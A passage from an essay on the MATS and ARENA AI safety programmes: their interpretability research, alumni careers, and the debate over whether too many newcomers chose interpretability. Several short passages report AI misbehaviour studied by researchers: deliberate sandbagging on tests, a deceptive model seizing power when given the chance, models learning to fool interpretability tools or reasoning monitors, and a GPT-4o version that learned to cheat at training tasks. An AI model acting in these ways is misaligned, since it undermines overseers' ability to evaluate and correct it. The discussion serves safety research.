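By 2025 the stream's scholars were working on much larger models, and some were testing whether the field's own tools were useful. As part of MATS, and with Nanda as senior author, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task. Earlier tests had mostly measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations. That is easy to measure, but it does not show that the autoencoder's features are the ones the model uses.

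The researchers trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling from a model's activations whether a headline made the front page. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and repeated the main tests on a Llama model. One kind of probe used the raw activations, and the other used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the yes and no examples. If those features were close to the model's own concepts, they should have helped most when examples were few or badly labelled.

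To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and picks the one that does best on held-out data, then asked whether adding autoencoder probes to the options would improve the results. With plenty of data, the practitioner would pick the autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and would do slightly worse on average than without that option. Adding the probes also brought no overall gain when data was scarce or imbalanced. For data with wrong labels, they compared the methods directly and again found no advantage for the autoencoder probes.

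For example, one feature seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. It almost perfectly distinguished English text that mentioned them from English text that didn't, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers translated the text into French, it scored only 0.64, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

Kantamneni and colleagues' early results were more favorable to autoencoders. When they let the autoencoder probes use every token of a text but the ordinary probes use only the last one, autoencoders won on 19.6% of tasks. When they let the ordinary probes use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%. This is a strong negative result about probing, and it shows how much a weak comparison can exaggerate a method's advantage. It doesn't show that autoencoders are useless for finding things nobody thought to look for, and Kantamneni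 and colleagues don't claim that it does.

In *Thought Anchors*, also a MATS project under Nanda, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analysed sentences instead of heads and features. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and each new word depends on all the earlier ones, so an account of what happens inside the model as it produces one word leaves most of that out. To measure how much a sentence matters, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, discarded the continuations that replaced it with a sentence of much the same meaning, and compared the final answers.

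In one problem, the model must work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its reasoning first heads towards 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three binary digits, not four. At the thirteenth sentence it switches to converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, jumps. Forcing an answer at that point would have missed the sentence's effect, because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across the sample, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that carried out calculations.

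Bogdan and colleagues used only 20 chains of thought, from ten mathematics problems chosen because the model sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong. They also tried two methods based on attention, and present the agreement between all three methods as support for their account. The methods do agree, but only weakly, with average correlations of about 0.2 between each attention method and the resampling results. One of the attention methods is also affected by a sentence's position in the chain, regardless of its content.

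## Where alumni went to work, and whether too many entered one field

Callum McDougall ran ARENA's second bootcamp in 2023 and then became a student in Nanda's MATS stream. McDougall then spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team before moving to interpretability work at Google DeepMind, where Nanda also works. McDougall returned to speak and help teach at ARENA's sixth bootcamp in September 2025.

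Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics and joined Nanda's stream in winter 2023–24. MATS lists him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. His team has published work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Three other alumni came through the stream of Evan Hubinger, whose main subject was deceptive AI:

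- Nina Panickssery's paper on steering Llama 2 won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL in 2024. She joined Anthropic as a research scientist and has since mentored MATS scholars herself.
- Jesse Hoogland became executive director of Timaeus, which works on developmental interpretability.
- Marius Hobbhahn wrote several pieces on interpretability during the programme, and now runs Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London.

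These profiles come from a page that MATS uses to attract applicants, so they are not typical. One alumnus told MATS in 2024 that they had applied for safety jobs for years and had started to doubt that it was worth continuing.

ARENA's figures cover everyone on a course, but only up to its last day. In autumn 2024, four of the 33 participants had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, and ARENA says another 24 were applying for such jobs or planned to. In autumn 2025, four of 27 had offers, and 23, including one of those four, were applying or planned to. Those four offers include ones to continue existing safety work, so the bootcamp can't have caused all of them.

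Some alumni went to work on making AI more capable, and MATS gives the jobs of three. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, although one of them also listed alignment. The third was helping startups that aimed to improve AI safety, so it is odd that MATS counted this as capabilities work. The survey may have missed others, because people who have left safety research have less reason to answer a safety programme's questions.

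### Training, selection and credentials

Someone like Bloom may do well after a programme because it taught him skills he lacked, because it selected someone who would have done well anyway, or because it gave him a credential and a paper that employers trust. Most of the careers above fit more than one of these explanations.

Selection probably explains a good deal of Bloom's career. In the summer of 2023, months before his MATS cohort began, he was already mentoring an ARENA project, and O'Rourke and McDougall report that most participants talked with him one-to-one about their projects and independent research. McDougall had written much of an interpretability course before studying the subject under anyone. Nanda may have improved both of them a lot, but neither was a beginner when he began teaching them.

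ARENA also selects for the outcome it later measures. One of its two main criteria is how likely an applicant is to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. When most participants then apply for safety jobs, that is partly because ARENA chose people who were already likely to do so.

Credentials are harder to separate from skill. Panickssery's award would help any applicant, but it is also evidence that she can do research. Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted ARENA straight after the 2023 bootcamp to ask which participants it was excited about, according to O'Rourke and McDougall, who take this as a sign that ARENA teaches skills the companies want. But the companies could equally have valued ARENA's opinion of the participants, which would be useful even if nobody had learned anything.

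Hobbhahn says that Apollo, which he co-founded, almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other, and the programme let them watch one another work before committing. The case is weaker for Hoogland's organisation, Timaeus, because its entry in MATS's survey says that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

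### What the 2024 survey can show

The best figures on alumni careers come from a 2024 MATS survey of alumni from its first four programmes, in all research areas. Of the 72 alumni who responded (46%), 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78% in alignment work.

The 72 respondents were 46% of alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total, and 78% of the respondents, or 56 people, worked in alignment. Because so many alumni didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. By 2026, when 631 people had taken part in MATS, the program reported a share of 75% on its website, for a slightly different category that includes security.

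MATS also asked how the programme had helped in hiring rounds. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, at 49%, while 38% said MATS had given them a stronger record to show employers. Only 8% said it had not contributed. These answers may come from few people, since just 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview. Applicants also know what they learned but rarely see how much the MATS name on their CV counted, so they are poor judges of why they were hired.

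The larger problem is that the survey has no comparison group, so it can't show what similar people did without MATS. The next cohort, in winter 2023–24, gives a rough idea. When MATS asked those scholars what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said alignment research with one, so a fair number were already heading into the field. Another 21% would have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and MATS could have made much more difference for them.

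A better comparison would use Nanda's selection process. His judgement is so noisy that candidates just above and just below the cutoff for the research phase should be about equally good. If those just above it had much better careers five years later, the research phase or its reputation would be the reason. This comparison would understate the value of the whole programme, because the rejected candidates also had five weeks of training and some got further help from Nanda.

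Nanda did not select Jay Bailey for the research phase in winter 2022–23, but Bailey later evaluated advanced models at the UK AI Security Institute. Bailey credits MATS with connections, knowledge and a collaborator on a funded project, so even if missing the research phase seems to have mattered little, the case does not show how Bailey would have fared without MATS.

### Did the programmes send too many people into interpretability?

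If the programmes changed people's careers, it matters which field they sent them to. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argued that too many junior safety researchers were choosing interpretability. He had taught at bootcamps and admitted he had pointed too many students towards it. His criticism applies to MATS and ARENA only if an outsized share of their alumni went into interpretability, they did so because it was easy to teach and start, and they would have reduced the risks of AI more by doing something else.

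The available measures of interpretability's share count quite different things:

| Programme | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2023 | final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | about 20% |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | talks on mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | talks on interpretability of any kind | 52% |
| ARENA, summer 2023 | taught days on transformers and interpretability | 8 of 24 (33%) |
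| ARENA, summer 2023 | final projects on interpretability | 14 of 16 (88%) |

The rise from 20% to 37% at MATS isn't reliable evidence of a trend, because one figure counts projects and the other counts talks. The summer figure also doesn't look disproportionate, since a third of that summer's projects involved evaluations (tests of what models can or will do) or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

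The winter figures are more convincing, and MATS accepted that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented. It had about 60 scholars when it estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. It worried that supporting too many mentors of one kind would accidentally steer the field. Nanda's ten scholars made up 16% of the cohort, so his stream can't account for all of the interpretability talks.

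The most striking figure, which Charbel-Raphaël emphasized, is that 14 of ARENA's 16 projects were on interpretability. In the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, McDougall objected that the projects were meant to give people practice in engineering and teamwork and did not have to concern safety. McDougall added that participants leaned towards interpretability because they spent their days around people doing interesting work on it. This is a good reason not to treat the 14 projects as career choices. It also supports the worry that too many people entered one field, because a shared office can draw newcomers into the field of the people already working there.

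### Was it the teaching?

O'Rourke and McDougall wrote in 2023 that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like their own ARENA had produced so much material for learning it. They said it also attracted people because experiments give quick feedback, beginners can start without much prior knowledge or computing power, and there are many open problems.

Charbel-Raphaël's account of how he started fits both explanations. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, looked for a way to use it, and took up interpretability without asking many questions. He later found that even a rough introduction to interpretability engaged students more than carefully prepared sessions on the risks of AI, so he began scheduling it early in his seminar to catch their attention. He also noted that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times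 as many people as its other technical hackathons.

Others in the discussion disagreed about the cause. One thought interpretability was almost the only area where junior researchers could be productive. Another suspected that a few organisations and individuals were funnelling newcomers into particular areas. A third thought people chose interpretability mainly because nobody had made as good a case for the alternatives.

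In 2024 ARENA added a week on evaluations, having found no good teaching material on the subject. If teaching material were the main attraction, evaluations should have started to catch up with interpretability. But in the autumn 2025 run, one of 27 participants chose evaluations as their favourite part of the course, while eight chose interpretability and nine chose reinforcement learning. A favourite week may not predict a career, and the evaluations material was newer. Still, this suggests that the subject itself accounts for much of the attraction, and that writing courses on other subjects will only partly change what people choose.

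### Would they have done more good elsewhere?

This claim matters most and has the least evidence. Charbel-Raphaël mainly argued against the hope of catching a deceptive model by looking inside it. He cited Hubinger's proposed eight-level scale of interpretability, on which the field had reached level two and only the top two levels would help against deception. He also quoted Hubinger's warning that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception when researchers examine it. Just as a factory robot doesn't plan for what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so. Researchers looking for a plan would then find nothing, even if the model would seize power when it got the chance.

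He thought that newcomers would do more good by testing models for dangerous capabilities, attacking their safeguards, or doing the technical work that regulation needs. He also preferred having models reason in readable English and monitoring that reasoning.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a more general case against mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large models are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by following molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind must leave out most of what the model does, including the rare cases where safety problems often arise. They also pointed to the field's poor track record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on one circuit in Chinchilla,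 and the components they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers said they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after these did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

The argument about length is weaker than it seems, because people can use an explanation without holding all of it in mind. Programmers do this with the source code of a large program, looking up the part that matters. The length is still daunting. Ryan Greenblatt, who was sceptical of the mechanistic approach, estimated in a reply to Charbel-Raphaël that a good explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 200,000 pages. He thought that mechanistic work probably had to succeed on about that scale to be useful, and that it was very far from doing so.

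Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing each part. Some interpretability scholars at MATS worked on similar methods, such as Panickssery's steering vectors. Hendrycks was himself a MATS mentor in 2023. If he and Hiscott are right, fewer scholars should be tracing circuits, but those who work on steering are already doing roughly what they recommend.

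Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, defended interpretability by comparing it to early work on electricity, whose uses nobody could have listed in advance. He called interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, but accepted that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight, which was most of Charbel-Raphaël's point about them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it by pointing to benefits outside safety, such as understanding the patterns that AI models find in DNA and proteins.

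Hubinger replied that Charbel-Raphaël had quoted him selectively. He thinks detecting deception with interpretability is very hard, but thinks the other methods are harder. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning could miss deception that the model doesn't write down in readable form.

Charbel-Raphaël had objected that interpretability could also help to make AI more capable, and that training a model against an interpretability tool teaches it to fool the tool. In what seems to be the most damaging reply, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that both objections apply to nearly any technique for building aligned models. They are reasons to move from that kind of research into governance, or to campaign for a long pause in AI development, but not reasons for a newcomer to choose another technical subject over interpretability.

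Shah argued that mechanistic interpretability might give researchers new abilities that other safety methods could use. For example, two models debating a question could criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as their stated arguments. But he had become less enthusiastic about working out by hand how a model performs a simple algorithmic task, because such projects reuse familiar techniques. Beginners tend to find these projects the easiest to start, and Shah's view of them was close to that of the field's critics.

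*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* adds that a general critique must show that the research is unlikely to help in the vast majority of plausible futures, which is a lot to prove. A programme director doesn't have to prove this to decide whether the next ten places would do more good in another stream.

Later evidence supports both sides. In a review of his essay, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that he had been too confident. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. By 2025, a commenter had cited OpenAI's work on a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat at its training tasks. The model scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but a sparse autoencoder showed that a feature linked to toxic personas was more active than in the original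 model. Interpretability researchers had promised this kind of warning, but this is one case, and a more active feature doesn't prove that the model would do harm.

Choosing the wrong field also does less harm if people can easily leave it. Hobbhahn published on interpretability and then founded an organisation that, as Charbel-Raphaël remarks, is mostly known for other work. Bailey went from Nanda's training phase to evaluating models. MATS's survey doesn't show how common these moves are, but if they are common, a few months of interpretability is a reasonable way into AI safety even for someone who should end up working on something else.

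### How the programmes and Nanda responded

MATS said after the winter of 2023–24 that it would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability and support more work on evaluations, oversight and control. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and requested a total of 223 scholars, but MATS had room for about 80. With help from 12 outside advisers, MATS accepted proportionally fewer of the interpretability applicants and more of those working on evaluations, oversight and control. The change was slightly smaller for scholars than for mentors because the accepted interpretability mentors received a somewhat larger share of the places. By 2026 MATS offered seven tracks, including governance, biological risk and computer security, and listed interpretability as one of several topics in its experimental research track.

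ARENA cut its teaching on transformers and interpretability from eight of 24 taught days in 2023 to five of 20 in autumn 2025. The share fell from 42% to 33% if the introductory week is left out in both years. Eight of the 27 participants in 2025 thought the course was too short, and a main reason was that they wanted two weeks on interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël welcomed the changes at both programmes.

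Nanda also gave up hope of completely reverse-engineering a large model and turned to practical uses of interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for this shift and for measuring progress by whether methods help with tasks that matter for safety. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly propose judging a finding by whether it helps someone outside interpretability research make a decision.

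Some people think this gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, and that the new standard compares it with methods that need less because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Projects that score well will then survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better. That is a risk for a stream whose scholars have 12 weeks to produce a paper. But practical tests can also catch false understanding. The sparse autoencoder feature convincingly seemed to stand for living rooms until Kantamneni and colleagues tested it on text translated into French.
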